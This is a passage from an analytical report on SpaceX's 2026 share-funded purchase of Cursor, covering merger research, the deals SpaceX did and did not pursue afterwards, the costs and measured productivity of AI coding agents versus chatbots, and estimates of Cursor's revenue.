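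Sellers can also break the loop by asking for more shares, or for cash, if they suspect that the buyer's shares are overpriced. The loop can run backward just as easily, as The Next Web acknowledged. For SpaceX, it reversed within weeks, before the company had paid for the deal that was supposed to show the loop at work.

### What happened to other companies that paid in shares?

Economists have long suspected that managers pay in shares when they think the shares are overpriced. Stewart Myers and Nicholas Majluf explained how investors respond in *Corporate Financing and Investment Decisions When Firms Have Information That Investors Do Not Have* (1984). Managers know more about their company than outsiders do. If they believe its shares are underpriced, they will avoid issuing more, even if that means passing up a good investment. Investors therefore treat a new share issue as a hint that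 the price is too high, and the price falls when the company announces the issue.

SpaceX's shares rose when it announced the Cursor merger, which The Next Web called the opposite of what typically happens. But the announcement gave investors little of the information Myers and Majluf had in mind, because SpaceX had arranged in April to pay in shares, before the market had set any price for them. The usual fall in the buyer's shares is also a finding about purchases of listed companies, and Cursor was private. Saeyoung Chang found in *Takeovers of Privately Held Targets, Methods of Payment, and Bidder Returns* (1998) that buyers' shares tended to rise when the buyers used them to pay for a private company. One explanation is that a private company's few owners inspect the buyer closely before accepting its shares, so their agreement is good news about the buyer. Cursor's owners had less reason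 than most to look closely, because the fixed dollar price protected them until the closing.

*Stock Market Driven Acquisitions* (2003), by Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny, presents a theory of mergers based on overpriced shares. In their model, managers are rational but share prices can be wrong. A company with overpriced shares uses them to buy a company whose price is closer to its true value. The buyer's shares later fall, but its long-term shareholders lose less than they would have without the purchase, because they now own part of a business that was less overpriced. The target's owners or managers agree to the deal because they plan to sell their shares soon or because it rewards them personally.

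In this theory, the buyer gains by being more overpriced than the target. That makes the theory hard to apply to Cursor, because investors were also paying very high prices for AI start-ups in 2026. If both companies were equally overpriced, SpaceX gained nothing from the exchange.

Highly valued companies have a poor record as buyers. In *Wealth Destruction on a Massive Scale?* (2005), Sara Moeller, Frederik Schlingemann and René Stulz measured how buyers' shares moved when American companies announced acquisitions. The buyers' shareholders lost $240 billion around announcements between 1998 and 2001, or 12 cents for every dollar spent, compared with $7 billion in the whole of the 1980s. Without 87 deals by companies with extremely high valuations, shareholders would have gained in the later period. SpaceX had a similarly high valuation in June 2026. However, a fall at the announcement may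 mean either that the purchase was bad or that the market took it as a sign that the buyer's shares were already overpriced.

In *Do Stock Mergers Create Value for Acquirers?* (2009), Pavel Savor and Qi Lu separated the effect of a deal from the effect of overpriced shares. They compared buyers that completed share-financed deals with buyers whose deals collapsed for outside reasons, such as a regulator's objection. Both groups had wanted to pay in shares, so both had probably thought their shares were overpriced. The buyers whose deals collapsed did worse afterward, and the gap was larger among those with the highest valuations. This supports Shleifer and Vishny's argument that companies benefit from using overpriced shares to make acquisitions before the price falls.

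Fangjian Fu, Leming Lin and Micah Officer reached nearly the opposite conclusion in *Acquisitions Driven by Stock Overvaluation* (2013). They found that overvalued buyers overpaid for their targets, which used up the advantage, and that the mergers did not improve performance. Such deals were most common at companies with weak oversight of managers. SpaceX's shareholders have very little power over Musk, so these findings apply to its future purchases. They apply less to Cursor's price, which was at most about a fifth above what venture investors were ready to pay in April.

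### AOL and Time Warner

AOL's purchase of Time Warner is the best-known example of a company buying another with overpriced shares. On 10 January 2000, near the top of the dot-com boom, the internet provider AOL agreed to combine with Time Warner, which owned magazines, cable networks and a film studio. AOL's shareholders would get 55% of the new company, although AOL contributed only about a fifth of its revenue.

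AOL's contract to buy Time Warner, unlike Cursor's, fixed the number of shares. Each Time Warner share would become 1.5 shares in the new company. With AOL's shares at about $73, the offer was worth roughly $110 per Time Warner share, which had been trading at about $65. When the merger closed a year later, AOL's price had dropped to about $47 and the offer was worth $71. Time Warner's shareholders bore the risk of that drop and lost most of their premium. Under a contract like Cursor's, AOL would have had to issue about 50% more shares to make up the difference.

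The combined company lost nearly $99 billion in 2002, mostly because it wrote down the value of businesses it had recorded at boom-time prices. AOL's shareholders still did well out of the exchange, although people usually describe the merger as a disaster for everyone. Suppose AOL was really worth $20 billion and Time Warner was worth about $84 billion, the value at which its shares had traded before the offer. Without the merger, AOL's owners would have ended up with $20 billion. With 55% of the combined $104 billion, they had $57 billion, almost three times as much, though still about two thirds less than their shares had been worth in January 2000. Their gain from the merger came from Time Warner's owners, who ended up with $47 billion instead of $84 billion.

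AOL gained so much because it bought a company with several times its revenue while AOL's shares were near their peak. Cursor is too small to benefit SpaceX's shareholders as much. If SpaceX's shares are overpriced and fall, owning Cursor will offset little of the shareholders' loss. If Cursor proves worthless, they will have lost about 3% of their company.

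## Has SpaceX gone on buying AI companies?

SpaceX does not appear to have bought another large AI company between 16 June 2026, when it agreed to buy Cursor, and 7 December. It reportedly approached one, the coding company Cognition, and it held merger talks with Tesla that ended without a deal. It signed one other large purchase, for radio frequencies for phone service, reportedly in cash.

### What would count as a spree?

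Nobody who predicted in June that SpaceX would make more purchases said how many, so any threshold for a spree is partly arbitrary. It should at least be higher than SpaceX's pace before the IPO, when the company agreed to four large deals involving its own shares, two of them with EchoStar, in under eight months. If SpaceX had only kept up that pace, Madsen would have been right that Musk would carry on, but the new phase of deals "in rapid succession" that Duprey predicted would not have begun.

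A reasonable test for these six months is four or more signed agreements to buy AI companies or suppliers of chips and computing capacity, each worth at least $1 billion and paid for mainly in SpaceX shares. The $1 billion minimum is low, at less than 0.1% of SpaceX's market value, but it excludes the small start-ups that every big technology company buys, often just to hire the staff. The test requires payment in shares because the June argument was that SpaceX's expensive shares would drive the buying.

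SpaceX signed no deal that meets the test. Its larger deals and reported attempts after Cursor were these:

| Date in 2026 | Target | Field | Price | Payment | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reported 19 August | Cognition | Coding agents | Not reported | Not reported | No sale; both companies denied the approach |
| 8 October | Grain Management's 800 MHz licences | Phone service | About $8 billion (reported) | Cash (reported) | Signed, subject to regulators' approval |
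| October to 7 December | Tesla | Electric cars, robotics | None agreed | Shares (reported) | Talks ended |

SpaceX could have made small purchases without announcing them, but a large one would have left traces. XTB's *SpaceX shares drop 6 after earnings*, a broker's summary of the second-quarter results, lists Cursor as the only acquisition among the company's major developments. In its third-quarter report, SpaceX named a combination with Tesla as the only possible deal among the uncertainties ahead and mentioned other acquisitions only in general terms.

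The share count sets a firmer limit on what SpaceX could have bought between 28 July and 15 October. It rose by only about 10 million shares more than the Cursor purchase accounts for. Those extra shares were worth about $1.5 billion at that autumn's prices, and ordinary share awards to employees could explain most of them. SpaceX therefore can't have completed another big share-funded purchase in those eleven weeks, though it could have bought smaller companies for cash.

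### The approach to Cognition

On 19 August, Bloomberg reported that SpaceX had approached Cognition about an acquisition and that Cognition had not pursued the idea. Cognition, a start-up founded in 2023, makes Devin, a coding agent that works through programming tasks largely unattended. Its customers include Mercedes-Benz and GE Aerospace.

Neither *Five days after buying Cursor for $60bn, SpaceX tried to buy Cognition* (Stanciuc, 2026) nor *SpaceX持续瞄准AI编程赛道 据称曾洽谈再收购一家初创公司* (财联社, 2026), a Chinese news agency's account of the same Bloomberg report, mentions a price or form of payment. SpaceX may never have made a formal offer. Stanciuc's headline also suggests more haste than the evidence supports. Bloomberg published its story five days after the Cursor purchase closed, so SpaceX approached Cognition earlier than that, possibly before the closing.

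SpaceX had reason to be interested in Cognition because its own AI unit was behind rivals in selling to businesses and had been through job cuts and reorganizations. According to Stanciuc, Musk had told staff that AI would bring in more revenue than rockets by September, and Cognition's commercial progress attracted SpaceX as much as its technology did. SpaceX already had a large coding business from Cursor, so buying Cognition would have done more to add customers than to fill a gap in its products.

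Cognition would have been expensive to buy. It raised $1 billion in May at a valuation of $26 billion, and by August it was in early talks with investors at $40 billion or more. SpaceX's shares were at about $138 the day after the Bloomberg report, so paying $40 billion in stock would have taken roughly 289 million new shares, or 2.1% of the enlarged company. At the 15 June price of $192.46, it would have taken 208 million.

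Cognition's chief executive, Scott Wu, had already told an interviewer in May that the new $1 billion would let the company stay independent, which he called very important. Cursor had a similar alternative in April, when investors were ready to put in another $2 billion, but it signed the option with SpaceX anyway. Even with a high share price, SpaceX can't buy a company whose owners would rather raise money from investors and keep control.

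Wu denied the Bloomberg report on X, writing that Cognition was not for sale and that "we haven't been talking". Benzinga's *Elon Musk Denies SpaceX Sought to Buy AI Startup Cognition* reports that Musk also denied it and said the two companies had discussed only "making sure Grok works well for their needs".

Perhaps SpaceX sounded out Cognition through a banker or an investor, and Wu never replied. He could then say with some truth that they had not been talking, but his first sentence would still be hard to defend. Both men had reasons to deny an approach. Rumours of a sale can unsettle customers and employees, and Musk would gain nothing from a public rejection. Bloomberg's unnamed sources may have had motives too, since news of a rich potential buyer helps a start-up that is seeking a higher valuation. SpaceX probably did approach Cognition in some form, but the public evidence isn't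 conclusive.

Bloomberg's sources also said the companies were still discussing ways to work together, which might include letting Cognition use SpaceX's computing capacity. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor began with a compute agreement tied to an option to buy, so a similar contract with Cognition could have been a first step towards another purchase. Musk's statement contradicts the sources' account, because he said the conversations were only about Grok. Neither company seems to have announced a compute deal since.

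### Airwaves for phones

On 8 October, SpaceX agreed to buy nationwide radio licences from Grain Management, an American investment firm. The licences cover 14 MHz of spectrum around 800 MHz, in paired blocks so that phones can send on one and receive on the other. SpaceX wants them for Starlink Mobile, its service connecting ordinary phones to satellites.

SpaceX's purchase of 800 MHz spectrum has nothing to do with AI. Neenan (2026), in *SpaceX Acquiring Grain Spectrum to Support Mobile Ambitions*, described it as a bid to improve coverage indoors. A satellite's signal is weak by the time it reaches a phone, and walls weaken it further, but low frequencies such as 800 MHz get through walls better than high ones. Telecompaper's *SpaceX buys more mobile spectrum in 800MHz band* added that the licences should also help SpaceX build a network of towers on the ground. The purchase fits a plan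 SpaceX had already announced. In August, its president, Gwynne Shotwell, said the company would soon compete with the three big American mobile carriers, as The Next Web reported in *Elon Musk said SpaceX will hit $1trn in revenue by 2030*.

The companies did not publish the price. *Earthquake in the Sky* (Hearn, 2026) cites the Wall Street Journal's sources, who put it at about $8 billion in cash. Shares in AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon fell about 6% each in after-hours trading. Musk called the licences "the last critical piece of the spectrum puzzle" for full phone coverage in the United States. This suggests that SpaceX does not expect to need another US spectrum purchase of this size. The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates the airwaves, still has to approve the deal.

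Grain had owned the licences for less than two months. T-Mobile agreed in March 2025 to sell them to Grain for $2.9 billion plus Grain's own 600 MHz licences (Broadband Breakfast, *Grain Looking to Market 800 MHz for Direct-to-Cell*, 2026), and Grain Management (2026) announced the completion of the purchase on 11 August. Grain's profit can't be calculated without a value for the 600 MHz licences, but SpaceX paid a price that had clearly risen since satellite companies became possible buyers.

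The form of payment matters more for the June predictions. SpaceX's shares traded above their IPO price around the time of the deal, at one point by more than a quarter. If management thought the shares were overpriced, as the "acquisition weapon" theory assumes, this was a chance to pay with them. SpaceX instead agreed to pay in cash, using nearly a sixth of what it held at the end of September. Grain may have insisted on cash, since an investment firm eventually has to pay its own investors. Even so, SpaceX's only large signed purchase in the period did not use the shares that were supposed to make buying easy.

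### Three of Duprey's four targets

SpaceX does not appear to have made an offer for Intel, GlobalFoundries or CoreWeave. All three are listed in the United States, so an agreed purchase would have required a public announcement. SpaceX also named none of them as a possible merger partner in its third-quarter report.

SpaceX's alternative to buying either of the two chipmakers is Terafab, its chip-making project with Tesla and Intel. In the third-quarter report, SpaceX still named Terafab as one of the initiatives on which its growth depends. A single advanced chip factory typically costs $20 billion or more and takes several years to build, and SpaceX has never manufactured processors on this scale. Buying Intel would give it working factories and thousands of experienced engineers at once.

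But it would not add to the world's supply of chips. Those factories are already in use, largely for Intel's own processors, and SpaceX would have to displace that work to make its own chips. Any buyer would also have to deal with the US government, which has held about a tenth of Intel since August 2025, and large chip mergers often need China's approval as well. Intel abandoned its own $5.4 billion purchase of the Israeli chipmaker Tower Semiconductor in 2023 when Chinese approval did not arrive in time. A buyer of GlobalFoundries would need to persuade Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi state fund that has held most of the shares since the company listed in 2021 and has no need to sell.

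SpaceX's spending also favours building over buying companies. Its capital expenditure reached $18.4 billion in the second quarter, more than six times the figure a year earlier, and most of it went on AI. At that rate, about every ten months SpaceX spends the price of Cursor on equipment and construction. It may be taking the same approach to energy. In late August, The Information reported that SpaceX was setting up a factory for turbine blades. Gas turbines power many new AI data centres, and the blades are among the hardest turbine parts to make.

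SpaceX now competes with CoreWeave in renting out computing capacity. XTB listed $14.1 billion of cloud-service contracts, apparently sold by SpaceX, among the company's second-quarter developments. Buying CoreWeave would give SpaceX more customers and data centres, but also CoreWeave's heavy debts. SpaceX can borrow on its own, and raised $25 billion from its first issue of senior notes in the same quarter.

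### The Tesla talks

Tesla was the only company on Duprey's list that SpaceX seriously pursued. Both companies formed special committees to consider a merger. On 21 October, Moon (2026) reported in *SpaceX and Tesla are exploring a possible merger* that Musk had said the merger was not certain to happen. A special committee consists of directors who are meant to be independent of a person with an interest on both sides, in this case Musk. Each committee negotiates for its own company's shareholders, which makes the result easier to defend in court.

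According to EconoTimes' *Tesla and SpaceX Committees Review Merger Without Announced Terms* (2026), Tesla's committee was considering closer ties, including a possible merger, while SpaceX's was assessing a combination and had made no decision. By the end of November, the Wall Street Journal was reporting that the companies could agree to an all-stock merger before the new year.

Shareholders would then have had to approve the merger. *SpaceX and Tesla Near a Merger* (Pritchard, 2026) pointed out that Tesla needed the support of half of all its shares, not just half of those voted. Under that rule, not voting has the same effect as voting against the merger. If owners of 70% of the shares took part, about 71% of them would have to vote in favour. Musk could win any vote at SpaceX on his own, but the many small Tesla investors who do not vote could have blocked the deal.

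On 7 December, Tesla told the Securities and Exchange Commission that it and SpaceX had "terminated discussions regarding a potential business combination", as quoted in TechSpot's *Tesla and SpaceX call off merger after failing to agree on terms* (2026). The committees could not agree on valuation, price and other terms. Tesla dissolved its committee and ended its advisers' engagements, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla, SpaceX End Merger Talks After Failing to Agree on Terms* (2026). Musk could start again with new committees, but no talks are under way.

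In an all-stock merger of two listed companies, the main number to settle is the exchange ratio, which is how many of the buyer's shares are exchanged for each of the seller's. The fall in SpaceX's share price since June had made that harder. Matching any given dollar price for a Tesla share took about 46% more SpaceX shares at early December's price of $132 than at the price of 15 June. Tesla's committee would also have had to judge whether even $132 was too high, because Tesla's shareholders would be keeping the SpaceX shares. Neither company has said how far apart the committees were, so it is impossible to tell whether the fall in SpaceX's share price determined the outcome.

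Granda had expected Musk's voting control to make deals easier, but the Tesla merger failed even though Musk ran both companies. The committees were needed because he had influence on both sides. His control helps most when SpaceX buys an independent company from willing owners, as it did with Cursor.

Duprey deserves some credit for naming Tesla, though it was the easiest of the four to guess. Tully had raised the possibility before SpaceX's shares began trading. The deal would also have been closer to a merger of equals than to Duprey's picture of a rich company buying what it lacks, since Tully estimated that SpaceX's shareholders would have given up nearly half of their company.

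### Did the pace change after the IPO?

SpaceX agreed to fewer large deals after its IPO than in the months before. Its large deals began in September 2025. Its earlier purchases were small, such as Swarm in 2021 and Pioneer Aerospace, a parachute supplier it bought for $2.2 million in 2023 after the supplier's parent company went bankrupt.

| Agreed | Deal | Value | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | EchoStar's AWS-4 and H-block licences | $17 billion | Half cash, half shares |
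| November 2025 | EchoStar's unpaired AWS-3 licences | $2.6 billion | Shares |
| February 2026 | xAI | About $250 billion | Shares |
| April 2026 | Option to buy Cursor | $60 billion | Shares |
| October 2026 | Grain's 800 MHz licences | About $8 billion | Cash |

SpaceX thus agreed to four large deals in the nine months before the IPO and one in the six months after it. The difference could be luck. If large deals happened at random and SpaceX kept to its earlier rate, it would still sign one or none in a period this short about 27% of the time, or 43% if the two EchoStar deals count as one. The record is therefore good evidence against a spree but only weak evidence of a slowdown.

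The fall in SpaceX's shares does not seem to explain why no spree followed. Even at $132 a share in early December, SpaceX was worth about $1.8 trillion, well above the $1.25 trillion at which investors valued it in April, when it signed the Cursor option. It had made all its large share-funded agreements at valuations below $1.8 trillion. If a high share price were enough to set off a run of purchases, the second half of 2026 should have been busier than the first.

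The EchoStar deals also show the risk of paying in shares. Chowdhry (2025), in *EchoStar To Sell Unpaired AWS-3 Spectrum Portfolio To SpaceX For $2.6 Billion*, reported that the companies valued the SpaceX shares using figures from September 2025. The larger deal, which Chowdhry had covered two months earlier, also used the valuation at signing for up to $8.5 billion of stock. The two deals total $11.1 billion of stock, which SpaceX's prospectus put at about 262 million shares, or $42 each. By early December 2026, that many shares were worth about $35 billion. Cursor's price was fixed in dollars, which protected SpaceX from this outcome.

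The Next Web had expected Anthropic and OpenAI to use shares for acquisitions in the same way once they were listed, but OpenAI had already begun before listing. In 2025 it agreed to use its own shares to buy io Products, the hardware start-up co-founded by the designer Jony Ive, in a deal worth about $6.5 billion, and the software-testing company Statsig for $1.1 billion. Anthropic bought Bun, which makes tools for running JavaScript code, in December 2025 without disclosing the terms. A listing gives sellers a market price and, once any lock-up ends, an easy way to sell their shares. Owners may accept a private company's shares without these advantages if they believe in its prospects, as the owners of xAI and EchoStar did with SpaceX.

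## Why would businesses pay more for coding agents than for chatbots?

The second June claim was that coding agents had replaced chatbots as the main source of AI's commercial value. Amanda Caswell, AI editor of the consumer technology site Tom's Guide, put it most bluntly in *SpaceX just spent $60 billion on Cursor*, published on the day of the merger agreement. Her headline said the purchase "proves AI chatbots aren't the future anymore".

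Caswell gave four reasons. Businesses pay for tools that make their staff more productive, while consumers use free chatbots. An employer can easily calculate the return on a tool that saves developers' time. Developers use AI all day and will often pay high subscription fees for it. The chat window is also becoming a way to control software that does the work itself, in customer support, research and shopping as well as coding.

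The venture capitalist Tomasz Tunguz (2026) wrote in April, when SpaceX announced its option on Cursor, that coding was the most important market in AI, ahead of chatbots, search and image generation. His evidence was the growth of Cursor, which he called the fastest-growing developer tool in history. That growth shows that the market for coding tools is large, but he did not compare it with the market for chatbots.

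Caswell's first reason is the weakest. Free products can be very profitable, as Google has shown with its search engine, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in early 2026. A better reason to expect businesses to pay more for agents is that agents do more of the job.

### One bug, two tools

Suppose an online shop charges the wrong sales tax whenever a customer uses a discount code. A developer using a chatbot finds the code she suspects is causing the error, pastes it into the chat and describes the problem. The chatbot replies with a corrected version. She copies it into the project and runs the tests, and if one fails, she pastes the error message into the chat.

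With a coding agent, she describes the bug once. The agent searches the project for the code that handles tax, reads the relevant files and plans a change. It edits the files, runs the tests, reads any error messages and edits again, until the tests pass or it gives up. She then reviews the result. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes agents that a developer supervises in real time from agents that work alone and return a finished change, but notes that products such as Anthropic's Claude Code now do both.

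In a small 2025 experiment, researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and All Hands AI asked 20 experienced users of GitHub Copilot, an assistant that offered chat and code suggestions, to do some tasks with Copilot and others with an agent called OpenHands. RDEL's *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* reports that participants completed 60% of tasks correctly with the agent and 25% with Copilot, and that successful participants spent about half as much active time with the agent. All Hands AI makes OpenHands, so it had an interest in the result.

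The agent also uses far more computing. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. As *FlowPlan* (2026) explains, each time an agent calls its model, it sends the whole conversation so far, including every file it has read and every test result. If the agent starts with c tokens of instructions and adds k tokens at each step, then over n steps the model processes

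n × c + k × n(n − 1) / 2

tokens of input. With 10,000 tokens of instructions, 3,000 more per step and 40 steps, that comes to 2.74 million. Doubling the number of steps nearly quadruples the total. A chat of four exchanges that grows by 1,000 tokens each time comes to 10,000. At $5 per million tokens, Anthropic's price for text sent to its Claude Opus 4.6 model, the chat costs 5 cents and the agent's work $13.70. Caching, in which the vendor stores text it has already processed and charges less to reuse it, might bring the agent's bill down to two or three dollars.

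*How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (Bai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found an even wider gap. Across eight models, mostly from 2025, and 500 real software problems, agents used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a typical chat about code. The cost was also hard to predict. When an agent tried the same problem four times, its most expensive run cost on average about twice as much as its cheapest, and spending more did not reliably produce a better answer.

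A flat monthly fee leaves the vendor to absorb this variation. On 1 June 2026, two weeks before SpaceX agreed to buy Cursor, Microsoft's GitHub began charging for Copilot by the tokens each customer used instead of by the number of requests. The Decoder's *GitHub Copilot switches to token-based billing in June 2026* reported that the business plan stayed at $19 a month per user and included credits of the same value. Customers can buy more when those run out. Usage billing lets a vendor's revenue grow with the amount of work customers hand over, but it moves risk to customers, who also pay for failed attempts. Much of the extra revenue goes on computing, so high spending on agents does not necessarily mean high profits.

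### Why code suits agents

Software development is "highly structured work", as Caswell said, and, more usefully, a computer can check much of the result. Developers write tests, short programs that run a piece of code and compare its output with the right answer. In the shop example, a test might apply a 10% discount to a $50 order and check the tax to the cent. The test runs in seconds and costs almost nothing, so an agent can make a mistake, find it and try again without using anyone's time.

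Few other kinds of office work provide such feedback. An agent that drafts a marketing plan gets no error message when the plan is bad, and the company may not find out for months. Code is also easy to undo, because developers save their work as a series of changes, called commits, and can reverse any of them.

However, tests catch only the mistakes that someone thought to test for. An agent's code can pass every test and still be slow, insecure or hard for the next developer to understand. An experienced developer usually has to spend time reading the code before the company relies on it.

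### What is the saving worth?

Take a developer who costs her employer $180,000 a year, including taxes and benefits, and works 1,800 hours. Each hour costs $100, and she works 150 hours a month. Anthropic says its business customers spend an average of $150 to $250 a month on Claude Code for each developer, so assume $200. If the agent saves h hours a month, the employer gains

$100 × h − $200

and breaks even at two hours, or little more than 1% of her working time.

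Her salary and the price of the tool change this only modestly. If her time costs $50 an hour, the employer breaks even at four hours. According to Anthropic, 90% of users cost less than $30 per active day. At $30 a day for 20 days, the bill is $600, so the employer breaks even at six hours. The hours saved matter much more. If the agent saves her 20 hours a month, the employer gains $1,800, nine times the $200 fee. If it slows her down, the employer loses her time as well as the fee.

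Extreme use of coding agents can cost more than they could plausibly save. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) cites a Fortune report that Meta's heaviest user averaged 281 billion tokens in 30 days, which could have cost more than $1.4 million. At $100 an hour, that would pay for the full working time of over 90 developers.

By the same formula, an employer that pays $30 a month for a chatbot breaks even if the chatbot saves a $100-an-hour employee just 18 minutes a month. A chatbot can therefore earn a higher return on each dollar than an agent does. Agents bring in more revenue per user because customers can give them more work, so an employer might spend hundreds of dollars a month and still save more than it spends.

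An employer pays a developer the same salary whether or not a coding agent saves time, so the employer gains only if the developer does something useful with the saved time or if it can hire fewer people.

### How much time do coding agents save?

Hours saved are the hardest part of the calculation to measure, because developers judge them badly. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, ran its first randomized trial from February to June 2025 (METR, 2026). According to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*, 16 experienced developers worked on 246 tasks in software projects they knew well. METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI, which mostly meant Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet models. Tasks with AI took 19% longer, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had overestimated AI's benefit by about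 40 percentage points.

An older result was more favorable. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* combined three field experiments covering 4,867 developers and found that those with access to AI completed 26% more tasks. The tool was an early assistant that suggested the next lines of code as the developer typed, so the result shows little about agents.

METR began a second trial in August 2025, with 57 developers, more than 800 tasks and the AI tools then available, including agents. The ten developers from the first trial finished tasks 18% faster with AI, and the 47 new recruits finished 4% faster. Both confidence intervals include zero, so neither group clearly benefited.

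METR thinks the second trial probably understates the benefit. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI but 20 by hand. Other developers declined to take part, perhaps partly because METR had cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, a reanalysis by the blogger TFD (2026), found a 6% speedup overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. This fits METR's explanation, since developers had the most reason to hold back those tasks.

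Studies of newer agents report larger gains, but they are not randomized. Murphy-Hill and colleagues studied Microsoft's engineers from January to April 2026, when Anthropic's best generally available models were Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. Engineers who took up Claude Code or GitHub's Copilot CLI merged 24% more pull requests (sets of code changes submitted for review) than the study's model predicted they would have without the tools, with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%. The gain lasted all four months, whereas in an earlier study of Cursor in open-source projects, gains disappeared by the third month. Murphy-Hill and colleagues work for Microsoft, which sells Copilot CLI.

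*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company that had told them in June 2025 to double their output within a year. The developers used Cursor at first and then mostly Claude Code, while Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5, Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6. Pull requests per developer rose by about 12% when developers started using AI and reached about 1.5 times the earlier level with continued use. The company came close to its target in the tenth month. It set no limit on tokens, and the researchers regard its results as an upper bound for the industry. Each reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests, and more and more reviewers approved changes without comment.

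Taking 60 of the developer's 150 monthly hours as coding, these results translate into very different returns:

| Study and period | Measured effect | Hours saved a month | Employer's gain after the $200 fee |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, early 2025 | Tasks take 19% longer | −11.4 | −$1,340 |
| METR, late 2025, new recruits | 4% faster | 2.4 | $40 |
| METR, late 2025, returning developers | 18% faster | 10.8 | $880 |
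| Murphy-Hill and colleagues, early 2026 | 24% more merged pull requests | 11.6 | $960 |
| He and colleagues, to April 2026 | 1.5 times as many pull requests | 20 | $1,800 |

The last two rows are calculated as if each extra pull request were worth as much as the earlier ones. Demirer and colleagues found reason to doubt this in data on more than 100,000 developers from 2022 to 2026, covering code completion and both kinds of agent. Developers who had adopted all three made 180% more commits but released only 30% more software. The number of new apps in the big app stores rose, but total use of new apps did not.

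Their explanation is that faster coding runs into work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. In their model, when AI multiplies the code reaching a stage by A and the human effort there stays the same, that stage's output rises by a factor of

[θ × A^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ)

where θ measures how much the stage depends on incoming code. Their estimate of how poorly code substitutes for human effort makes ρ equal to −3. If θ is one half, doubling the code raises the stage's output by 21%, and even an unlimited supply of free code raises it by only 26%. An employer that wants more from its agents would therefore do better to speed up review than to buy more code.

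Workers report a similar gap between speed and value. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said they worked three times as fast with AI, but that their work was only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question's wording. One reason is that people use AI for jobs that were not worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for a minor project. METR's own staff, who knew how much developers in METR's first trial had overestimated AI, reported the smallest gains in value.

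A much larger randomized trial may narrow the range. Bennett and colleagues (2026), in *A Field Experiment on the Future of Software Development*, registered a one-day experiment at a large Indian IT company in August 2026. They assigned 6,806 employees to work without AI, with Anthropic's small Haiku model, or with Haiku plus the stronger Sonnet and Opus models. The researchers graded the code with hidden tests and excluded tasks that the best model could solve alone on its first attempt. The registration lists no results, so the best randomized evidence still comes from the tools of late 2025. Today's agents probably save more time than those did.

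None of these measures of output includes the learning that developers can lose by using AI. In a trial by Anthropic, 52 engineers learned an unfamiliar programming library with or without AI help. Those with AI finished only slightly sooner and averaged 50% on a quiz about what they had just used, compared with 67% for the others, PPC Land reported. An employer that relies on developers to review an agent's code has reason to care whether those developers understand it.

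### Does Cursor's price prove the point?

The Cursor purchase shows what one buyer would pay for one company. SpaceX had its own reasons to want a coding business, paid in shares, and would have owed $10 billion for backing out. Even if the price was right for SpaceX, it is weak evidence of what chatbots are worth. Investors valued OpenAI, best known for ChatGPT, at $500 billion in October 2025. By Caswell's reasoning, that price would have proved that chatbots were the future.

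The difference between chatbots and coding agents is also partly a matter of labels. ChatGPT and Claude began as chatbots and now include agents that write and run code. Cursor has had a chat panel since 2023, and its users still type instructions to the agent. Caswell accepts this when she calls the chat box a command center, so her argument is about what the software does after it receives an instruction.

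She has good evidence for that narrower point. Customers may still type into the same window, but GitHub's change in billing and spending on Claude Code suggest that businesses increasingly pay for the work the agent then does. In mid-2025, Anthropic's *Manage costs effectively* gave an average of about $50 to $60 a month per developer, roughly a quarter to a third of the 2026 figure. The average cost per day only about doubled, from $6 to $13, so developers were probably also using the agent on more days. Some of the rise may come from a different mix of customers, but businesses that saw no benefit probably wouldn't let their bills grow this fast.

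Caswell expects the same to happen outside coding, which is less certain. In customer support, a company can roughly test an agent's work by checking whether the customer comes back with the same complaint. In shopping, the customer may not discover the agent's mistake until the parcel arrives.

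## How much of AI's revenue comes from coding, and who keeps it?

Coding probably earned AI companies about as much as chatbots did in the third quarter of 2026, but the figures are too incomplete to tell which earned more. Anthropic, OpenAI and Cursor together took in about $28 billion, and for nearly four fifths of that, there is no public data on what customers used the AI for. Cursor seems to have kept little or nothing of what its customers paid, because it spent the money on models and computing.

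### Cursor's revenue in 2026

Reports from the first half of 2026 put Cursor's annualized revenue between $2 billion and $4 billion. They differ mostly because they came out at different times, while the company was growing by a fifth or more every month. One of the lower figures, Techzine's $2.6 billion in June, covers only sales to businesses.

| Date | Annualized revenue | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
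| End of 2025 | $1.2 billion | Sacra |
| Early 2026 | Over $2 billion | Techzine |
| 21 May 2026 | $3 billion | Bloomberg |
| June 2026 | $2.6 billion, businesses only | Techzine |
| 16 June 2026 | $4 billion | Lazarus |

The $4 billion figure is the least certain. Lazarus wrote only that Cursor had reached it "as of this year", without giving a month or a definition. Sacra has the same number but dates it to 2025, which must be a mistake, since the same sentence puts the end of 2025 at $1.2 billion. Lazarus and Sacra may share a source. Still, the figure fits Cursor's earlier growth. If Bloomberg's $3 billion was for the end of April, Cursor would have reached $4 billion around the middle of June at the same pace. Businesses would then have supplied about two thirds of its revenue.

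SpaceX has not published a separate revenue figure for Cursor since the purchase closed. Its AI unit had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter, almost three times as much as in the second (Gerut, 2026, *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*). SpaceX owned Cursor for only 48 days of that quarter. At $4 billion a year, Cursor would have contributed about $530 million in those days, or 7% of the unit's revenue. Most of the rest was probably rent that other AI companies paid for computing capacity.

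Annualized revenue also runs far ahead of what a fast-growing company has actually earned. If it grows steadily by a factor of g over a year and ends the year at R, sales for the whole year come to

R × (1 − 1/g) / ln g

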